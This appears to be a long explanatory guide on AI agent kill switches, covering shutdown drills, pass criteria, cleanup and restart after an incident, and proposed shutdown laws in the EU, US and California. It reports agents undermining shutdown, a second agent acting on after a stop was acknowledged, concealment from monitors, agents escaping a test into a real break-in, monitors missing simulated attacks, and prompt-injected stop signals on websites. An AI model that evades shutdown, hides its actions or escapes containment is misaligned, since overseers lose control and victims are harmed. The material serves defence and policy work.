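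Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that an agent can undermine a kill switch without intending to if shutdown is an obstacle to its objective. The article criticises a set of risk-management guidelines from Berkeley for recommending shutdown mechanisms without explaining how they would still work against such an agent.

An out-of-band stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. It also handles forged requests better, because the company can have the harness, rather than the model, check the signature on a stop command and carry it out. The model then doesn't have to judge whether a stop command is genuine, and a forged one written on an invoice has no effect.

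The company can also tell the model to stop, but only after the switch has cut its access to the bank. If the agent still requests payments, the payment checker will refuse and record them, and staff will know to look closely at any other agents running the same model.

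## Testing the stop, cleaning up and restarting

The invoice company can't be sure its kill switch works until somebody uses it, and the first use shouldn't be in an emergency. In November 2026 Homeland Security Newswire carried a proposal for a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost its access and stopped acting. Organisations would run the drill with agents working as a team, and would give agents no access to systems until they were sure the agents would stop.

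That last condition creates a problem, because a drill can't test revoking an agent's access if the agent has none. The company can run the first drills on copies of its bank service, mailbox and supplier database. It should then repeat them on the real systems with a very low payment cap, since a copy may handle a revoked key differently from the real bank.

### A drill on the invoice agent

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless changes to make, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, and withdraws its permission halfway through. The invoice company could adapt this as follows:

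1. Staff load a normal day's invoices and start all the agents that usually work together. Some payments are waiting in the queue, a script is running, and another job is due at midnight.
2. Someone outside the team raises the alarm at a random moment. Staff know that a drill will happen that month, but not when.
3. The person on duty stops the agents by following the written procedure. An observer notes the time of the order and doesn't help.
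4. The observer checks that everything has ceased, using a machine and logins that the agents have never had.
5. The stop stays in place until after midnight, because an hour of silence proves nothing about the midnight job.
6. Staff restart the work and account for every invoice.

For the fourth step, the observer needs evidence from outside the agents and their control panel:

| What should have ceased | Where the observer checks |
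|---|---|
| Processes | The cloud host's list of running machines, and the programs on each |
| Credentials | The service that accepts each key, by trying the old key |
| Connections | The firewall's log, including connections opened before the order |
| Queued payments | The bank's own list |
| Helper agents | The model provider's record of requests, and the logs of each helper's tools |

Tsipursky warns that a green light on a dashboard isn't enough. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical example in which the operator sees only that a military logistics system has acknowledged an order to stop, while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

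Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that payments already sent may still go through. The observer should therefore record the state of every payment when the stop is ordered and compare it with the state afterwards.

### Making the drill harder

The first drill tests the easiest case, with one set of agents, the usual operator on duty and the controls available. Later drills should change one of these conditions at a time, so that staff can tell what caused a failure. Drills after that should combine the changes.

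When a system has **several agents**, the drill should begin after the invoice agent has passed work to its helpers. Stanford Law School criticises UC Berkeley's *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (February 2026) for treating shutdown as though it ended a single entity, because an agent may already have delegated tasks and handed out keys to other agents, and stopping it does not stop them.

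The criticism applies to two of the profile's provisions, Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile calls for automatic shutdown when an agent reaches systems outside its scope or crosses a risk threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort. It also calls for organisations to decide in advance how severe an event must be to warrant a partial or complete shutdown. Elsewhere, the profile recommends that evaluators test agents together and under partial system failures and deadlines. Running the shutdown during one of those tests would answer much of Stanford's objection.

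When **the usual operator is absent**, a deputy has to rely on the written procedure and their own login. SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. The company should find out by raising the alarm on a Saturday.

When **the control panel is unavailable**, staff have to stop the machines through the cloud host and ask the bank to block the key. They may find that the bank's emergency number is in a document they can open only through the panel, or that the bank won't take instructions from the deputy. Both problems are easy to fix before an emergency.

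### Published results

No organisation appears to have published the results of a stand-down drill, although several have published related exercises. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a control that breaks persistent loops. These were small experiments in code, without the staff and outside services that a company's stop depends on.

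*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. In 2024, CISA ran a four-hour exercise on AI security incidents with more than 50 experts from government and industry. Both exercises were discussions, which were useful for finding out who would call whom but did not require anyone to stop an agent.

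The most informative published audit concerns monitoring. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitors missed the same 20 attacks in every trial, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 in some trials but not others. A single trial of any of those 12 could therefore have passed or failed by luck, and so could a single drill of the stop. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. None of this shows whether Anthropic could stop an agent after an alarm.

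In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills and independent external auditors among the recommendations. These may produce more results, but the document doesn't require anyone to publish them.

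### Pass criteria that an outsider can check

The company should set its pass marks before the drill and give an outside checker the raw logs. Reasonable marks for the invoice agent might be:

| Measure | Calculation | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last action | From the order to the last action in any outside log | 60 seconds or less in every drill |
| Credentials revoked | Keys that the services now refuse, divided by all the agents' keys | 100 per cent |
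| Actions after the order | Payments, emails and record changes | At most three payments and nothing else |
| Recovery of interrupted work | Invoices that end in the correct state, divided by all those in progress | 100 per cent, with none paid twice |

The first mark applies to each drill separately because an average can hide a serious failure. If nine drills take ten seconds each and the tenth takes eight minutes, the average is 57 seconds. Eurasia Review also notes that averages can hide delays that exceed a safety deadline, and recommends that programmes report the configuration, workload and failure conditions behind each result.

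The company should get the list of keys from the services that issued them. Otherwise, a key missing from its own inventory would still work after the stop without lowering the score. Revoking 11 of 12 keys is also a misleading result if the remaining key gives access to the bank account. If a log is missing, the company should count the drill as failed, because nobody can show that the agents stopped.

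Passing several drills gives only statistical assurance. By the method behind the 3/n rule, 12 clean monthly drills are still compatible with a kill switch that fails about 22 per cent of the time. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent would take 300 clean drills, or 25 years of monthly ones. Automated nightly drills on the test copy could reach 300 in ten months, but they would test only the software, not the people.

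A drill tests only the failures it includes, so if every drill starts with a well-behaved agent, the company won't learn whether staff can find a hidden script. In some drills, a tester can plant a harmless foothold, such as a scheduled job that writes the time to a file, and see whether staff find it. The company also needs another drill whenever it introduces a new model, tool or permission.

### Cleaning up after a real stop

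#### Preserve the evidence

Shutting down a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of a script. If the machine is cut off from the network and the bank, staff can take a few minutes to save an image of that memory before shutting it down. If the agent can still act, they should stop it immediately and accept the loss.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies' practices include preserving model weights and the environments in which agents ran, to the extent investigators need them. For the invoice agent, that means the exact model and adapter, the system prompt, the saved memory, the harness and every log. Ezell and colleagues add information about the tools, and recommend that developers and deployers keep such records for investigators. The company should promptly ask its model provider and bank to keep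 their records too, in case they routinely delete old ones.

The agent must not have been able to edit these records. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) compares this risk to the 1995 collapse of Barings, a British bank. Nick Leeson, who ran the bank's Singapore trading and controlled the office that recorded his trades, had concealed losses of about £827 million. SANS asks whether a team could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering. Storing a hash of each log entry on a separate system as soon as the entry arrives would reveal later changes, but not an entry that was false from the start.

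There may be far too many files for a team to read. Teams often use a language model to sort through them, and SANS asks whether a team could switch to a model it controls if its provider's model refused to process the files.

#### Search for footholds, then replace keys

Staff should list every account, key, scheduled job, script, mail-forwarding rule and memory note, and compare the list with one from before the trouble began. They should choose that earlier date carefully, because the first alert may have come weeks after the agent first overstepped. According to National Law Review, the US agencies' document also lists copies of model weights and unmonitored model use as particular concerns.

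The company should remove the footholds and close the route the agent used before it issues new keys, because a surviving script may read the new ones. It should then replace every key the agent could have read, including those it doesn't seem to have used. SANS asks how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did so "for real rather than on paper". An operator who has never tried may find that the payroll system also depends on one of the old keys.

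#### Rebuild and notify

Rebuilding a machine from a clean image is usually safer than trying to remove everything the agent left on it. The image has to predate the agent's first bad action, or the company may reinstall what the agent left. Staff also have to correct the supplier records. If a supplier's bank account details changed during the incident, a clerk should check them by telephoning the supplier on a number from a document that predates the incident.

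The bank needs to hear first, while it may still be able to recall payments. Suppliers whose data or money may be involved should hear next, before the investigation ends, so they can change passwords and watch for false invoices. If a component was at fault, its supplier and its other users need a warning too.

In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA list coordinating with affected parties as a separate practice from notifying government and informing the public. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance's definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, which according to National Law Review include prompt injections and deliberate backdoors. On the first day the invoice company probably won't know which kind of incident it has, and a supplier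 who has lost money needs the same warning either way.

### Conditions for a restart

Under the Berkeley profile, organisations should investigate the root cause of a shutdown and decide which fixes they need before reactivating the agent. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes, which helps when several things went wrong. For example, if the agent paid $14,000 on a doubtful invoice, its training may have rewarded closing invoices, the purchase-order lookup may have failed, and the agent may have misread the error as approval. If the organisation repaired only the lookup, the agent could still fail when another tool breaks. OpenAI made this sort of mistake when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July 2026.

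The company should recreate the failure in a test copy, apply the fix, and run the same test again. How many runs it needs depends on how often the failure occurred:

| Failure rate before the fix | Chance of 20 clean runs if the fix does nothing | Clean runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

If nobody can recreate the failure, the company doesn't know whether it has found the cause. It could still bring back the agent for work where the same failure would do little harm, such as matching invoices to orders while clerks make every payment.

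The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies also want operators to check before a restart that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. That is a good time for another drill, since staff may have disabled a control during the clean-up and forgotten to turn it back on.

An agent should then regain its authority in steps. The invoice agent could start by recommending payments for a clerk to make, then pay up to $500 by itself, then $2,000, and finally $10,000, with a daily cap at each stage. Observer recommends widening permissions only for tasks that somebody has independently tested, and limiting them according to how much harm a failure could do. After the July incident, OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each research workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

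One named person should decide whether to restart the agents and sign a record of the cause, the tests and any remaining doubts. NIST, NSA and CISA want senior leadership to be satisfied with the risk before agents resume. At the invoice company, the finance director could make the decision, with a second person's approval. The engineer who wrote the fix and the manager whose invoices are piling up should give evidence, but neither is well placed to judge it.

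### The cost of staying stopped

A long stop harms the business. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight, and the article adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* argues that a broad shutdown can do more damage than the incident, and favours revoking access to particular systems. Its author works for a software vendor, but the advice is sound when the company knows which systems the agent reached. Companies often don't know this early in an incident, which is a reason to stop more systems at first and restore the unaffected ones later.

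The company can decide whether to wait another day by comparing the cost of that day with the loss it expects to avoid. Suppose each day costs $15,000 in temporary staff and late fees, and a second failure would cost $500,000. If another day of testing would reduce the chance of that failure from 10 to 4 per cent, it would save an expected 0.06 × $500,000 = $30,000, so the company should wait. If a further day would reduce the chance only from 4 to 3 per cent, the expected saving would be $5,000, and the company should restart.

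If the company restarts the agent in steps and caps the loss at $20,000, the first extra day of testing is worth only $1,200, so the company could sensibly bring back a restricted agent sooner. But the cap doesn't limit the harm from leaked supplier data, so the company may have to wait longer to restore the agent's email access than its ability to make payments.

The company can also reduce what it loses each day the agent is stopped. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential work without the AI, so that they don't become too dependent on it to withdraw its authority. At ten minutes an invoice, paying 1,000 invoices by hand would take 21 clerks a full day, and the company almost certainly can't spare that many. But perhaps only 100 are due that week, and two or three clerks could pay those in a day if they still know how and have their own bank logins.

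## Legal shutdown powers and agents beyond the operator's reach

The invoice company has so far decided for itself when to stop and restart its agent. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States want developers to be able to stop their models too, and some want officials to have the power to order a stop. Of the measures below, only the EU's was law in December 2026, and its stop requirement did not yet apply. An order works only on computers its recipient controls, so it may not stop a model that someone else has downloaded or stolen.

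### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that human overseers can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, so the requirement wouldn't apply to it.

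The requirement was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, a bank that uses a high-risk system must be able to stop its own copy, and its staff decide when to do so. The article doesn't require the developer to be able to stop every customer's copy at once. Article 93 comes closer to a shutdown power because it lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider can withdraw a model from its own service, but it has no practical way to recall copies that other people have downloaded.

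### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to the draft that Lieu published, dated 13 July, the bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.
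- It offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The invoice company wouldn't qualify, but the provider of its model might.

A covered company would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It could therefore stop one customer's agents without stopping everyone's. The draft doesn't say whether shutting the system down includes copies that other people hold.

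The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of incident count:

- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
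- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by loosening its own safety restrictions.

Only one of these requires a minimum amount of harm. An invoice agent that hid a single false payment from a monitor could meet the definition, though the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

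Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would have the developer carry out an order itself, without giving officials direct access to its servers. The developer would also preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary.

A company that broke the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours, so the fine alone might not persuade it to switch off its main product.

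PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, lists cosponsors of the "AI Kill Switch" bill from both parties who joined up to 5 October, but no roll-call vote. Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

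#### Would it have covered the incidents behind it?

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by two incidents: the Hugging Face break-in, and the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had such advanced hacking abilities that the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. The draft bill doesn't clearly cover either incident.

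The draft bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

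An emergency order would also have come too late to stop the break-in. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not connect the attack to OpenAI's agents until about a week after it ended, so officials would not have known which company to send it to. The inspection afterwards might have been more useful. If the bill had covered the research model, an inspector might have found the last running copy before OpenAI did on 29 July.

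A dangerous ability in one of Anthropic's models is not one of the draft's four kinds of incident. The emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred, though the draft also tells Homeland Security to consider requiring slower responses, disabled features and other graduated measures when there is a credible risk of one. Some supporters describe the power more broadly. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, says it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

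The Anthropic case still gives the sponsors a good argument. Officials shut down a model using a law written for another purpose, and a dedicated law could set out who decides, how the company appeals and what Congress must be told. To cover that case, though, the sponsors would have to add dangerous capabilities to the list of triggers, which would also give officials more discretion.

### Other American proposals

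The Stop Rogue AI Act directs NIST, the US standards agency, to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its sponsors want businesses and federal agencies to be able to find and stop rogue agents inside their own networks. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents they have, who built them or what they can access.

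This would be more useful to the invoice company than a power over its model provider. An employee might have set up an agent without permission, or a supplier might have included one in a software update. The company could cut that agent's access without knowing which model it uses. But a standard helps only those who adopt it, and it can't reach an agent on somebody else's network.

On 19 November three members of Congress released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the bill would include emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The outline is less specific than the AI Kill Switch Act about what would count as such a danger.

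#### California's recommendations

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight that asked state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out that the order doesn't require anyone to install a kill switch, although many headlines described it as a kill switch order. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* adds that the officials and experts had to consider whether a mandatory kill switch was technically feasible and whether somebody independent should keep checking that it worked.

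According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the resulting report recommends requiring companies to develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

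Unlike the federal bill, this would let officials act before an incident. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain its own system. That would make it a last resort, but it could also delay a shutdown if a company promised to act but moved slowly.

The verification is useful because outsiders can't easily judge a developer's claim that it can stop a model. It also depends on auditors being willing to report bad news. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting AI companies choose them.

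None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Lawmakers could propose bills from 7 December, and Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect intends to work with them from January. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to perform a "full shutdown", which it defined to cover only models and derivatives under the developer's control. That definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves, which the developer would have had no way to shut down.

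### One order and two invoice agents

Suppose two companies run identical invoice agents. One agent sends its requests to a model on the developer's computers. The other uses the same model, but its company downloaded the weights and runs them on an office machine. At noon both agents start paying 20 false invoices a minute. Officials immediately order the developer to shut down the model, and the developer finishes at 12:10.

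The hosted agent has made 200 payments by then. Its next request to the model returns an error, so the payments stop unless the agent has a backup model or a script already running. The order works wherever the harness runs, even if an intruder has copied it to a laptop in another country, because every decision must come from the developer's computers.

The downloaded agent keeps making payments after 12:10 because it doesn't need the developer's permission or a connection to the developer. If nobody at the company notices until 6 p.m., it will have made 7,200 payments. The developer can remove the file from its website and warn the people who downloaded it, but only the company, its bank or someone else who controls the agent's access can stop the payments.

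If 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99 per cent delete their copies when the developer asks, 100 copies remain. The people who ignore the request are more likely than the others to be misusing the model.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can stop | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers | One customer's access or the whole service | The operator |
| A cloud company's computers, under licence | Whatever the contract and software allow | The cloud company or the operator |
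| The operator's computer, from downloaded weights | New downloads from the official source | The operator, its host or its bank |
| A thief's computer, from stolen weights | Nothing directly | The thief's host, or the police |
| A foreign provider's computers | Nothing, unless it is the provider | The provider, its government or local network operators |

Shutting down even a hosted agent takes more than one switch. Axios notes that a company could turn off individual servers, but that powerful systems run across many computers. The agent may also have left code on its victims' machines, which the victims have to remove themselves.

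The AI Kill Switch Act leaves much of the open-weights problem to later rules. When Homeland Security updates the definitions, it must consider how a developer makes a model's weights available. As drafted, the bill probably doesn't cover a developer that only publishes weights, unless a download counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. A non-commercial project would be exempt either way.

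Lieu has argued that the urgent problem is closed-weight models, which are "already doing" unauthorised hacks. That argument fits the summer's incidents, all of which involved models that their developers or licensed testers could switch off. It is less reassuring about the future, because an agent could empty a bank account without using the most capable model.

The draft doesn't require a covered company to be American, and it lets Homeland Security investigate outside the United States where the law allows. But a foreign provider with no staff, customers or property in the country has little reason to obey an order or pay a fine. The US could ask the provider's government for help or try to block access to the service, though blocking would not affect copies already downloaded.

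### Stopping agents through hosts, chips and websites

If the developer can't reach a copy of the model, a cloud host might be able to stop it by shutting down the rented machine it runs on. The host doesn't need to know anything about the model's goals, and this works on both downloaded and stolen weights.

A shutdown order to a cloud host works best for very large models. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Just holding the weights requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and most thieves would have to rent those. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card in a desktop computer. No cloud host is involved in that case, so the order could go only to the computer's owner.

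The host also has to know which customer to stop. It can see a machine's traffic and computing use, but usually not what the machine is working on, and many legitimate customers run large models all day. If the evidence points to one account, the host can cut that account's machine off from the network and save an image of it for investigators. Searching for every machine running a particular model would be much more intrusive and would miss copies on hosts that refuse to cooperate.

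**Controls built into chips** could, in principle, reach machines that no cloud company manages. In one kind of proposal, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. An outside authority renews the licence periodically and can stop the chip by refusing to renew it. This resembles the expiring bank key, but with much longer delays. If licences last 30 days and the order comes at a random moment, the chip keeps running for 15 days on average, long enough for an agent making 20 payments a minute to make 432,000 payments.

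Hourly licences would be quicker, but a fault in the licensing service could then halt every data centre that depends on it. The chip also might not be able to distinguish a rogue agent from a hospital's booking system, so refusing a licence would stop both. Chips sold before the scheme began would be unaffected, and owners have plenty of time to tamper with chips in their own buildings. Chip controls therefore seem better suited to keeping large clusters out of the wrong hands than to stopping an agent during an attack.

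**Signals on websites** would let potential victims try to stop an agent themselves. A site owner adds text telling a visiting agent to halt, in the hope that the agent's model will read and follow it. This is a defensive use of prompt injection, and it doesn't require the owner to know who runs the agent or which country it is in.

The ShutdownMod tests suggest this could be unreliable. False stop requests hidden in the models' data usually halted Gemini 3.1 Pro but never halted Qwen 3.8 27B. The models were doing harmless work, so the rates could differ for an agent in the middle of an attack.

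Site owners and operators also want conflicting things, because operators need their agents to ignore commands from strangers. As developers make models better at ignoring them, the website signals will work less often. A signed signal that the harness checks would solve this for honest operators, but someone running an agent to attack websites would leave the check out.

A site owner is therefore better off blocking the agent's connection and revoking any login it has used. A warning sign takes almost no effort to add and may stop some careless agents, but the owner shouldn't depend on it.

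### Objections to a central shutdown power

#### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown order would affect all of a model's users, including those whose agents have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and the concern is more serious for a hospital or a power company.

Suppose a model has 100,000 business customers, and a day without it costs each of them $5,000. A full shutdown then costs $500 million a day. If officials think there is a 2 per cent chance that the model will cause $10 billion of damage that day, the shutdown prevents an expected loss of $200 million, which is less than it costs. Suspending only the 1,000 customers who use the riskiest feature would cost $5 million and, if it halved the risk, would prevent an expected loss of $100 million.

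The sponsors' answer is a graduated response. The draft would require Homeland Security to consider rules that let a company slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move a service to a backup or earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing those rules. The emergency clause itself requires only that the action be proportionate. California's proposal is stricter because it would require the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the order would have to end once the danger has passed.

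Supporters also argue that the ability to shut agents down will help the industry. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. This is a good argument for building a shutdown capability, but it leaves open whether a government official should be able to use it. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, which is a separate question from who may order a shutdown.

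#### Abuse and theft

A government could use the power against a company it dislikes or just before an election. The draft also requires a covered company to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service, and an emergency order may include such suspensions. In a real incident, a suspension could stop an attacker quickly, but an official could also use one to cut off a critic if the official could connect it to the incident.

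The draft bill includes some safeguards. The Secretary must consult two other senior officials and report to Congress on the reasons for the order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The order stays in force meanwhile. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days. But the draft keeps the non-public information that companies submit out of freedom of information requests, so the public may never see the evidence. The bill would be safer if an order expired after a few days unless a court renewed it.

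Because the company carries out the order, an intruder who broke into Homeland Security's computers could not directly switch off a model. The intruder might still send a convincing false order, and a developer facing fines of $20 million a day would feel pressure to obey quickly. Developers should agree in advance on how to confirm that an order is real, using a contact that doesn't appear in the order. A developer's own shutdown controls also create a risk, because they would be a valuable target for intruders.

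#### Orders on weak evidence

Officials will often have to decide whether to order a shutdown before they know what happened. Bureau of AI objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" is a measurement. UA.News' account of the California report uses the phrase "compelling evidence", which is also a matter of judgement. The AI Kill Switch Act lists more specific events, but one of them is concealment of an "intention", which even researchers with full access to a model find hard to establish.

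Requiring stronger evidence would prevent some mistaken shutdowns but delay justified ones. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model might resist by hiding its motives or copying itself across the internet. A long inquiry would give it time to do so. A reasonable compromise is to require less evidence for steps that are easy to reverse. Given a credible warning, officials could order a few accounts paused for an hour, but they would need logs from outside the agent or a victim's records before shutting down the whole model.

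Faster reporting would also help. The federal draft gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In July the agents were inside Hugging Face for only three days. California's panel wants to cut the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. That would still be too slow to stop an attack like the one in July, but it could help officials prevent another.
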